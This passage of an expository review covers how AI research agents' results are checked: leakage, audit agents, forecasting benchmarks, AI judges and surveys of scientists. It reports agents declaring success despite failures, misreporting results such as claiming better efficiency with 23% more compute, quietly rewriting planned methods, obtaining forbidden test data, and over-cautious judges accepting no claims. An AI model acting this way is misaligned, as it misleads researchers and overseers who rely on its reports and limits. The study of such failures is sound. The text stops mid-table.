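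A failed rerun is also hard to interpret. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and the rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so Shen and colleagues classed the result as blocked rather than wrong.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes how an agent's code can depart from its plan. In one of the paper's four attempts at automated research, the plan called for a method that searches through a tree of possible actions. Training hit time limits after 1% of its steps, and the coding agent rewrote the program around a simpler, standard method. Such a program may run without errors but fail to test the original idea. Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that passed a code audit and was accepted by a conference for AI-written research.

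### Data leakage

Code can also match the paper exactly and still give a misleading result. Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a model during training and inflates its measured accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. Some of the errors were elementary, such as having no separate test set or leaving copies of the same record in both the training and test sets. Others are hard to notice without knowledge of the subject. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Another claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested the model on more images from the patients it had trained on.

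Kapoor and Narayanan then reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that used separate training and test data and had published all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and all four had leakage. In a paper by Wang, the complex model's advantage was 0.14 in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace. Wang had reused a data set in which the missing values were already filled in. If those values draw on the test cases, the training data contain some information about the test answers. After correction, the advantage fell to 0.01 in Wang's paper and disappeared in the other three.

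Wang's code and data were public, so a rerun should have returned the 0.14. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan reject "same code, same data" as a definition of reproducibility and also require a correct analysis. They also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models, a problem that rerunning would not reveal. One paper's test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and its model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

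Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The total cannot be converted into an error rate, because the list includes only fields where someone looked for errors. A listed paper's claim may also still be true, even though the evidence for it is faulty.

More recent work has measured how much each mistake raises AUC. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared correct and leaky analyses on 2,047 data sets, and Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, did the same on eight. The table gives the average rise.

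| Mistake | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rescaling the training and test data together | at most 0.005 | about 0 |
| Choosing input variables with the help of test outcomes | negligible, but 0.018 with many variables | 0.019 |
| Training on copies of test cases | over 0.07 in extreme cases | 0.015 |
| Choosing the model with the best test score | 0.040 | not tested |
| Reporting the best of ten random starts | 0.045 | not tested |

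The last two rows matter most for agents, which can quickly try many versions of an analysis. Suppose ten models are each truly 80% accurate and someone tests them on 400 cases. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 83% on average, and the best of 100 about 85%. If a paper reports only the best model, every rerun will reproduce its 83% or 85%, even though its true accuracy is 80%. Larger test sets reduce the problem, and in Roth's data the gain from picking the best random start had disappeared by 5,000 cases. Both studies used conventional models on tables of data, so the size of these effects may differ for neural networks trained on images or proteins.

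Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested research agents on a data set in which they had deliberately made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, so that a properly evaluated model could not be expected to score above about 80% or 70%. One agent, The AI Scientist v2, never showed any of the kinds of leakage they had defined. But some of its papers did not disclose that it had evaluated its model on a subset of the data, or on new data it had generated. Some of the reported scores were above the expected limit.

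### Code, seeds and traces

To find out how many versions of an analysis an agent tried, a reader needs the trace, which is the record of what the agent did, including the attempts it abandoned. The final program is not enough, and rerunning the agent is a poor substitute because a language model may make different choices the next time.

*Autonomous Research Agents*, the August 2026 survey, found that developers had released code for 20 (83%) of the 24 systems that someone could in principle run, but seeds or traces for only nine (38%). The survey did not test whether the code works.

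The team also looked for closed loops, in which each result determines the next step. It counted a loop as externally validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker determined whether the result should change the next hypothesis. Nine systems had closed loops. Seven relied on an internal score, and the developers of an eighth offered no outside evidence for its loop. Only CAMEO, a materials laboratory from 2020 that did not use a language model, had a validated loop. ChatBattery does use a language model, and its final candidate was measured in a laboratory, but too late to guide the search.

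These classifications are less certain than the counts of released code. A second coder labelled ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released material but only 50% of the labels for autonomy, which include whether a system has a closed loop. The second coder read only abstracts, while the first read full papers, which probably explains some of the disagreement. The conclusion that no language-model system had a validated loop therefore depends on a strict definition and largely on one person's reading.

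The survey also ranks the available checks from most to least sound:

| Tier | Check |
|---|---|
| I | A formal proof that a proof assistant accepts |
| II | Running code against tests or a simulator |
| III | A physical measurement |
| IV | Comparing a claim with the source it cites |
| V | A score from a model trained to judge results |
| VI | Human expert judgement |
| VII | Weak signals, such as agreement among agents |
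| VIII | A language model's opinion, often of its own work |

One paper may need several of these checks, as when a proof assistant checks a proof and a person checks what the theorem means. The survey warns that readers may trust the rest of a paper more because its best-checked part held up. The survey's ordering of the tiers suits computer science, where the question is often how a program behaves. For a claim about nature, though, a measurement in Tier III can settle questions that running code in Tier II cannot.

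### One health survey, two findings

An experiment in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* shows how far two analyses that look sound can diverge. Two agents received the same 2017–2018 data from NHANES, an American health survey. The researchers told Agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and told Agent B to find no relation. Each agent could decide whom to include, how to weight the participants, which other factors to adjust for and how to construct the depression measure (the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27), as long as an epidemiologist could defend its choices.

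| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

Agent B reported an estimate of +0.0005 per nmol/L, and the table shows ten times that value for comparison. Agent A concluded that the association was small but significant, while Agent B concluded that there was no evidence of an association.

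Each analysis would reproduce exactly, because the survey data are public and do not change, and each agent's program fixes all the choices that led to its result. The agents differed in these choices, which a rerun repeats without testing. A reader also cannot tell from the program what goal the agent was pursuing when it made those choices.

If each of the four choices had three defensible options, there would be 81 possible analyses. Even if vitamin D had nothing to do with depression, on average about four of the 81 would be significant at the 5% level, and an agent could report one of them. Running all 81 and publishing the range of estimates would take little computing time and be far more informative than rerunning a single analysis.

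The agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. Agent B's interval includes Agent A's estimate of −0.045, so the two analyses are compatible. Both are also compatible with an effect too small to matter to a patient. By Agent A's estimate, someone with 50 nmol/L more vitamin D would score only about 0.2 points lower.

The agents in this single demonstration were following instructions, so it does not show how often agents slant an analysis on their own. Trehan and Chopra's experience suggests that agents sometimes do. Their agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, and people had to tone down the claims in the one paper that was accepted.

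### Publishing the best attempt to refute a claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes a "falsification-first" standard, under which a claim from an agent's analysis is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Scientists have long known they should look for ways a result could fail, but doing so took time they could spend on the next paper. Having an agent run these checks takes almost none of their time. Under the proposal, journals would require a runnable version of each analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to break the main claim.

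The vitamin D example can test this standard. Suppose a journal published Agent A's finding with Agent B's analysis as the attempted refutation. Readers would learn that the association is no longer significant under some defensible choices, which they could not have learned from Agent A's paper alone. But they might also wrongly conclude that Agent B had refuted the finding. Agent B's interval is about 2.4 times as wide as Agent A's, so its analysis provides only about a sixth as much information.

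An agent can make an effect lose statistical significance by using less data. With a random quarter of the participants, Agent A's interval would be twice as wide, and the result would fail to reach significance about half the time even if the true effect were exactly −0.045. The standard therefore needs to define what counts as a refutation. A reasonable rule is that the new analysis must be precise enough to exclude the original estimate, not merely fail to find an effect.

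Authors who want to publish have an incentive to choose a weak attack on their claim, one it will survive. Agents run by reviewers would help, since a reviewer usually has less to gain from the claim.

Like POPPER's tests, an attack that uses only existing data cannot distinguish causation from correlation. For example, low vitamin D may be correlated with depression because depressed people go outdoors less and so make less of the vitamin. Under the proposal, an agent's findings therefore remain hypotheses until an experiment tests them, and agents would help design experiments that could distinguish the competing explanations.

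### Checking Kosmos one statement at a time

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, takes a data set and a broad goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes three or four reports. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the agent's reports. The scientists did their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited, and marked each statement as supported or refuted.

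| Type of statement | Accurate | Approximate count |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The company also built the system and chose the reports, which it describes as representative. Still, the scientists' independent analyses are a better test than a rerun, because they could expose a mistake in Kosmos's code.

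Statements about what the data mean are the weakest type, but often the ones readers care about most. In one run, Kosmos analysed the chemistry of mouse brains during protective cooling of the body. Its estimates of how the 15 most important substances changed were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos also concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. The data could not settle this, because they recorded the amount of each substance but not how fast the brain was producing it.

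In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who did not work on Kosmos, tried to refute three of its hypotheses about radiation. They compared each proposed gene or group of genes with thousands chosen at random. One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would have a stronger response to radiation through p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer. This implies a positive correlation, but the correlation was −0.40, and 76% of random groups of five genes had one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but they had only four types of cell, which is too few to confirm or refute it. Four cell types can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a perfect match between two rankings would have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

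The hypothesis they count as a success also needs more evidence. Kosmos had proposed that the activity of a gene called CDO1 predicts part of the radiation response in breast cancer cells. Across 16 types of cell the correlation was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes correlated at least as strongly. That would be impressive if Kosmos had picked CDO1 before looking at the data, but much less so if it searched the same data for the best match, because about 78 of 20,000 genes would do as well. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same data as Kosmos and that new data would be better. They class the third hypothesis, that a group of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns, as uncertain. The group ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random groups did, but the size of its effect was unremarkable.

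### Audit agents

Experts cannot spend this much time on every report, so researchers are testing whether another AI system can do some of the checking. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves its code, data and reasoning at every step, and audit agents that can search those records. To test the auditors, they took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better than they were. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

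They scored the auditors by F1, which combines the share of altered claims found, R, with the share of accusations that were correct, P:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full records, about what it would get by finding 24 of the 25 altered claims and making one false accusation. With only the report, it scored 0.268, which would mean it found about four of the 25 if all its accusations were correct. Accusing all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the low score suggests that most of the altered claims looked plausible.

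Auditors did less well with records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent, even though these contained the relevant evidence. One altered claim raised the share of stars observed through a certain filter from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the summary pointed to. Another alteration removed a warning that the same data had been used to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, which concealed the kind of selection that Roth found damaging.

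These tests measure whether a report agrees with its records. If an agent faithfully recorded and reported a flawed analysis, the auditor could find nothing to correct. Deliberate alterations may also be easier to find than agents' own mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested their auditing system, ReAgent, on mistakes AutoSOTA had actually made. ReAgent's published scores imply that it flagged 39 of the 96 projects for a mismatch between paper and code, and that 23 of those flags were correct. It missed five projects that had a mismatch. A person would still have to check the 39 flagged projects, but not all 96.

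Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and its code, and they reported 21 problems, one of which matched an error the researchers had inserted. The other four also had the records and an audit agent, and 14 of their 33 reports matched inserted errors. The difference is large for such a small study, though some of the unmatched reports may have been real errors that the researchers had not inserted.

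The most convincing result came from an unplanned error. DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict how mutations affect proteins and had been instructed not to obtain the test data. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round of work in which it happened. The team returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. Kosmos had also retrieved test answers from the internet, so the team left it out of the comparison. In either case, rerunning the final model would have reproduced its score without revealing the leak.

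Anyone choosing an auditor needs to know whether it can reject a result as well as confirm one. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes ReplicatorBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate studies from the social and behavioural sciences. Some of those studies are known not to replicate, so an agent cannot do well by confirming everything.

### Tracing each claim to its evidence

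Good records help only if a reader can find the right part of them quickly. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that verifying a research agent's claims must take far less effort than producing them. They propose that every claim carry links to the reasoning and sources behind it, and that each link be labelled to show whether the source supports or contradicts the claim. They would judge an agent by four measures:

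- coverage: the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source
- soundness: the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim
- contradiction transparency: the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses
- audit effort: the average time an expert needs to check a claim

An ordinary log records what the agent did but not why it drew a conclusion, so it is not enough for an audit. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation, and the paper still reported improved efficiency. Evaluators spent hours working through code and logs to find out what had happened. If the claim had been linked to the measured computation, a reader could have seen the contradiction in minutes.

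The figures for Kosmos give a rough idea of how much time links could save. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an average run does about 4.1 months of expert work, or roughly 710 hours. If a run produced 120 statements and an expert spent two hours redoing the analysis behind each one, the check would take 240 hours. If links cut those two hours to 15 minutes, it would take 30 hours, about 4% of the estimated time for the original work. Kosmos already cites a paper or a piece of analysis for each statement, but nobody has yet shown that an expert can check one in 15 minutes.

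Most of the difficulty lies in soundness. Rasheed and colleagues cite a study in which the citation accuracy of research agents ranged from 40% to 80%. They also describe a chemistry agent that planned correct reactions but attributed the conditions to papers that had used different catalysts. Software can easily confirm that a cited paper exists, but deciding whether it supports the claim takes judgement. If a language model makes that decision, the check drops towards the bottom of the survey's ranking. Experts could check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate how often it is wrong.

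Rasheed and colleagues also want the links to preserve the reasoning that led the agent to its conclusion. If Koskinen is right that a justification need not resemble the thinking behind it, preserving it is not essential, as long as readers can see the evidence both for and against a claim.

Links work best for applications, where a claim such as "this gene is more active in cooled brains" depends on one analysis that a reader can open and check. A claim about a general mechanism may depend on dozens of results, none of which shows it directly. A reader who confirms every link must still decide whether the results together favour that mechanism over its rivals.

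## Experts and AI models judging results without an experiment

Scientists have to estimate what is true without testing it when they review a paper, decide which mechanism a set of results favours, or choose which hypotheses deserve laboratory time. AI models can now produce such estimates at almost no cost. To measure how good the estimates are, researchers ask people and models to predict answers that the researchers already know.

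### Predicting the results of experiments

An early test, BrainBench, asked language models and neuroscientists to pick the published version of a neuroscience abstract over an altered one. The altered version read coherently but had a different result, for example "increases" in place of "decreases". Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found that the models chose the published abstract more often than the neuroscientists did. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes 100 cases that GPT-4 had altered and 171 neuroscientists who each judged three of them. The models' lead was larger on the cases that neuroscientists had altered, so the models were not simply recognising GPT-4's style.

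BrainBench is easier than judging a new hypothesis, because the judge sees two results and knows that exactly one is real. Forecasting an effect from scratch is closer to what scientists need. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested such forecasts on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. A high correlation shows that the forecasts ranked the effects roughly correctly, but the predicted sizes could still be wrong, since a forecaster who doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), also concludes that language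 models can predict the results of social science experiments.

Results seem harder to predict in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments correctly 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however confident they were.

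Suppose, for simplicity, that all the experts' predictions fell into those two groups. For their average accuracy to be 20%, the predictable group would need to contain 20 of every 100 experiments, and the experts would be right about 16 of them. A laboratory could postpone those 20 tests and spend its money on the other 80. Although the best model was more accurate overall, the laboratory could not do the same with the models' predictions because it would not know which ones to rely on.

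### Forecasting advances and replications

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Asked which of several approaches would achieve an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% on whether an advance would happen by a given date, below the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

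One question was whether, by December 2025, anyone would show that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. Researchers had published this result, but GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a new and narrow finding was unlikely to appear in time. It answered yes to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen the pain relief.

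These questions test both whether a claim is true and whether somebody will publish it by the deadline, so a model could be right about the pharmacology and still answer incorrectly. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future doesn't fully explain its poor score. The multiple-choice score has a different weakness, because a scientist with an open problem has no list that is certain to include the answer. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own methods, they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what researchers had done. The models' proposals scored between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility, so many were plausible but were not the methods that had worked.

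Forecasting whether a published result will replicate is easier than forecasting an untested result, because the original experiment already provides some evidence. In a prediction market, experts trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, and the price estimates the chance of success. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) finds that a purely statistical measure also predicts replications well and proposes it as a low-cost alternative. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a model that estimated the chance of replication from the text of more than 14,000 psychology articles.

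A study's statistics alone can help predict whether its result will replicate. Suppose the original study estimated an effect exactly right and another team repeats it with the same number of participants. If the original p-value was 0.05, the repeat has about a 50% chance of reaching significance. If it was 0.001, the chance is about 91%. Real chances are usually lower, because journals prefer significant results and published effects therefore tend to be too large. Such forecasts can help scientists decide which published findings to use as premises, but they can't be made for an untested hypothesis.

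### Accepting or rejecting a claim

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests whether teams of AI agents that criticise claims and try to refute them can lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. It covers biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea is new. The tests used five models.

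Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and answered "uncertain" so often that they missed many true claims. In many conditions they accepted no claims, so their false discovery rate was undefined. GPT-5.4, by contrast, accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75.

That figure depends heavily on the share of false claims in the test set. If a judge accepts everything, its false discovery rate equals that share, which here must have been about three-quarters. On a set with 10% false claims, the same behaviour would have given a rate of about 0.10, even though the judge would have filtered out almost nothing in either case. A false discovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate before filtering and the number of true claims that the filter rejected.

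Repeated self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, raised the false discovery rate for every model tested. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) offers an explanation. A model reviewing its own work often approves the faulty premise it started from, and a group of similar agents can come to agree without any new evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives an early example from ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on a language model, where GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own results. The audit agents described earlier did much better, but they could check the claims against code and data.

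### Finding errors in published papers

A reviewer can also look for a specific mistake, which someone else can then confirm. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 32 were serious enough for a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched an acknowledged error, so a person would have had to read about 16 reports for each match.

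Those results are now out of date. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested AI on 26 of the SPOT papers, which contain 29 errors in equations and proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, and Google's tool, PAT, found 26. PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, has separate agents check each section, and combines their reports.

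The improvement is smaller than a rise from 21% to 90% suggests. The 21% covers every kind of error, including duplicated images, and Son and colleagues graded the answers more strictly. With four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors. The papers date from 2024 onwards, so a 2026 model may have been trained on the withdrawal notices. Since every paper in the test contained an error, the result does not show how often PAT would wrongly report an error in a sound paper.

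Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, and PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. A survey of authors gives some idea of its false alarms.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
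| Would use it again | 97% | 92.1% |

The authors who replied may have been more satisfied than those who didn't, but many of them evidently thought it worth reading some wrong criticisms to find a serious mistake. An author who knows the proof can dismiss a bad criticism quickly, which an outside reader may not be able to do.

PAT's most convincing result was a counterexample to a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces, a type of infinite-dimensional space. The single model call had accepted the claim. Any specialist can verify the counterexample by derivation, without relying on PAT's judgement. Most claims about nature cannot be checked this way, because a paper's hypothesis can be false even if the paper contains no mistakes.

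Ma argues that prose makes reviewing needlessly hard because authors compress a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into linear text, and every reviewer has to reconstruct that network. He proposes publishing a "blueprint" alongside the paper to link each claim to its evidence, much as Rasheed and colleagues want research agents to do. A person or a model could then check one short argument at a time.

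### Choosing between research proposals

Judgments of proposals are harder to score, because nobody knows how the research would have turned out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner.

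Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

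The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Strength at other tasks did not help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

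TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. They also had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussion. A reader of the version of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time to reason helped Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at its low effort setting to 60% at its maximum.

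### Why a panel of AI judges may add little

A majority vote among many judges who are each right 60% of the time works very well if their errors are independent. But models learn from much of the same text, and a mistake that is common in that text can mislead all of them. In the last column below, the judges all give the same answer to half of the questions, with a 60% chance of being right, and answer the other half independently.

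| Number of judges | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if half the answers are shared |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |

In the last column, no number of judges can raise the accuracy above 80%. Voting lowers accuracy if the judges are usually wrong about a type of question. Eleven independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 25% of the time. A panel could share an error such as the physicists' old belief that single-minus gluon amplitudes are zero. Models trained on the earlier literature would probably all have rejected the new formula, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence against it.

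SPOT gives a rough measure of how much repeated judgements overlap. In a single attempt, o3 found 18.4% of the errors. If every attempt had the same independent chance of finding each error, four attempts would find about 56% (1 − 0.816⁴). They found 37.8%, because o3 found some errors repeatedly and missed others every time. The extra attempts helped about half as much as independence would predict, and each one also added false alarms for someone to read.

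Different models can be more useful than repeated runs of one. In SPOT, o3 found none of the duplicated images in four attempts, while GPT-4.1, which was much weaker on equations, found 44.4%. People may add more variety. *Confidence-weighted integration* combined neuroscientists' and models' judgements on BrainBench, giving more weight to confident answers, and reports that this improved decisions even though the models clearly outperformed the neuroscientists when each worked alone. But experts also read the same textbooks and journals, and discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them, so Baig and colleagues were right to measure agreement against researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

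### Ranking candidates for the laboratory

A judge who is too unreliable to certify a hypothesis can still save many experiments. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of which are true, and a laboratory can test 100. The judge scores every hypothesis, and the laboratory tests the 100 with the highest scores. The table assumes that the scores of true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width.

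| How often the judge scores a true hypothesis above a false one | True hypotheses among the 100 tested | Tests per true hypothesis |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (guessing) | 5 | 20 |
| 60% | about 9 | about 12 |
| 80% | about 21 | about 5 |

At $100,000 per test, the 80% judge would reduce the cost of finding each true hypothesis from $2 million to about $480,000. But 79 of the 100 chosen hypotheses would still be false, so accepting them based on their scores would be a serious mistake. The savings depend on the judge doing as well on new hypotheses as on old ones.

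A score for how useful a judge is for this purpose must count both kinds of mistake. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) proposes a score that, within a fixed number of tests, subtracts a penalty for each false candidate selected and another for leaving too many candidates undecided. A pipeline that always answers "uncertain" would then lose points rather than appear safe. The team proved the score's mathematical properties in Lean, but the proof doesn't establish how large the penalties should be, which depends on what a wasted test costs and what a missed discovery would have been worth.

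Ranking works best for applications that resemble past successes, such as another drug for a well-studied target. A new principle is likely to get a low score because it disagrees with what the judges have learned. GPT-5.4 rejected the opioid result partly because it was new. Testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked hypotheses, as described earlier, would show how often a judge makes this mistake.

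## How scientists check in practice: surveys, usage records and claimed discoveries

Ranking hypotheses helps a laboratory choose its tests but does not give it more time to run them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, draws on a survey of scientists, 15 million interactions with Google's AI model Gemini, and a list of more than 2,600 specialised models. Hall reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

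Bottlenecks should move in this way if AI speeds up desk work and little else. In the cancer replications described earlier, designing the protocol, analysing the data and writing up took 54 of the 197 weeks. Scientists in an OpenAI survey estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. If AI sped up this desk work by the same factor, it would take about 28 weeks, and a replication would take 171 weeks, only 13% less. Laboratory work would rise from 46% to 53% of the total. Codreanu and colleagues also find that scientists put most of the time they save back into research, so some of it probably goes into proposing more hypotheses for the same laboratory to test.

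The average saving was nearly seven hours a week, but checking uses up part of it. Codreanu told Hall that among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three-quarters, so at the average saving, about half of these scientists check for no longer than that each week. In the experiment by Queen and colleagues, an hour was too short for people to find most of the errors in one AI-written paper, even with its code. Unless scientists use AI mainly for things that are quick to check, they probably give much of its output only a quick look.

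Checking also takes longer in some fields than in others, which Codreanu says affects how useful AI is in each. In an hour, a mathematician may settle a claim, while a biologist may learn only whether a hypothesis is worth testing. The survey counts both as checking. Automated laboratories could run more of the biologist's tests, but James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that so far they are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder.

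With 637 people, random sampling error is about plus or minus four percentage points. Recruitment is a larger source of error, because the researchers found the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Nearly half of the respondents used AI every day. The question about backlogs also doesn't cover how large they are or whether the new hypotheses are any good. Backlogs can grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a laboratory losing two technicians.

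### What chat logs count as checking

Records of what people type avoid some of the problems of memory and self-report. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the figure was 31.8%, and a request counted as followed up if the scientist's next message about a scientific task, in the same conversation and within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision.

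This measure counts some actions that are not verification and misses most verification. Asking ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph counts as following up, but opening the cited paper, running the code on one's own computer or testing the hypothesis in the laboratory does not. The true share of answers that scientists check could therefore be well above or well below a third.

Liao and colleagues also found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more expertise. The scientists may have focused on the answers most likely to be wrong, or ChatGPT's first answers to hard questions may have needed more revision, and the logs are consistent with both explanations.

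OpenAI's accompanying survey covered 251 of the scientists. About 45% said that having to check or correct AI's answers limited its value, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, by the Chinese journalist 许 (2026). But when asked to choose up to three things that held back their research, only 25.5% chose difficulty in validating or reproducing results, compared with 51.8% for lack of time or staff and 43.8% for lack of money. The 25.5% figure may understate how hard validation is, because a scientist who cannot test a hypothesis without another technician might reasonably choose lack of staff.

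The logs provide little evidence about long reports by research agents. Requests for a complete autonomous study made up only 0.4% of the average scientist's scientific messages. Counting messages also gives a grammar question the same weight as a request that starts hours of work and produces dozens of claims.

More than a quarter of the scientists also used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid its use in peer review. If authors and reviewers rely on the same model, it may miss its own mistakes when used to review the paper.

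### Sessions, tasks and researchers' time

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) describes a similar study of about 207,000 research sessions with Claude from consumer accounts in August and September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) compares what researchers used Claude for with Anthropic's estimates of how they spend their working time.

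| Task | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions | Estimated share of working time |
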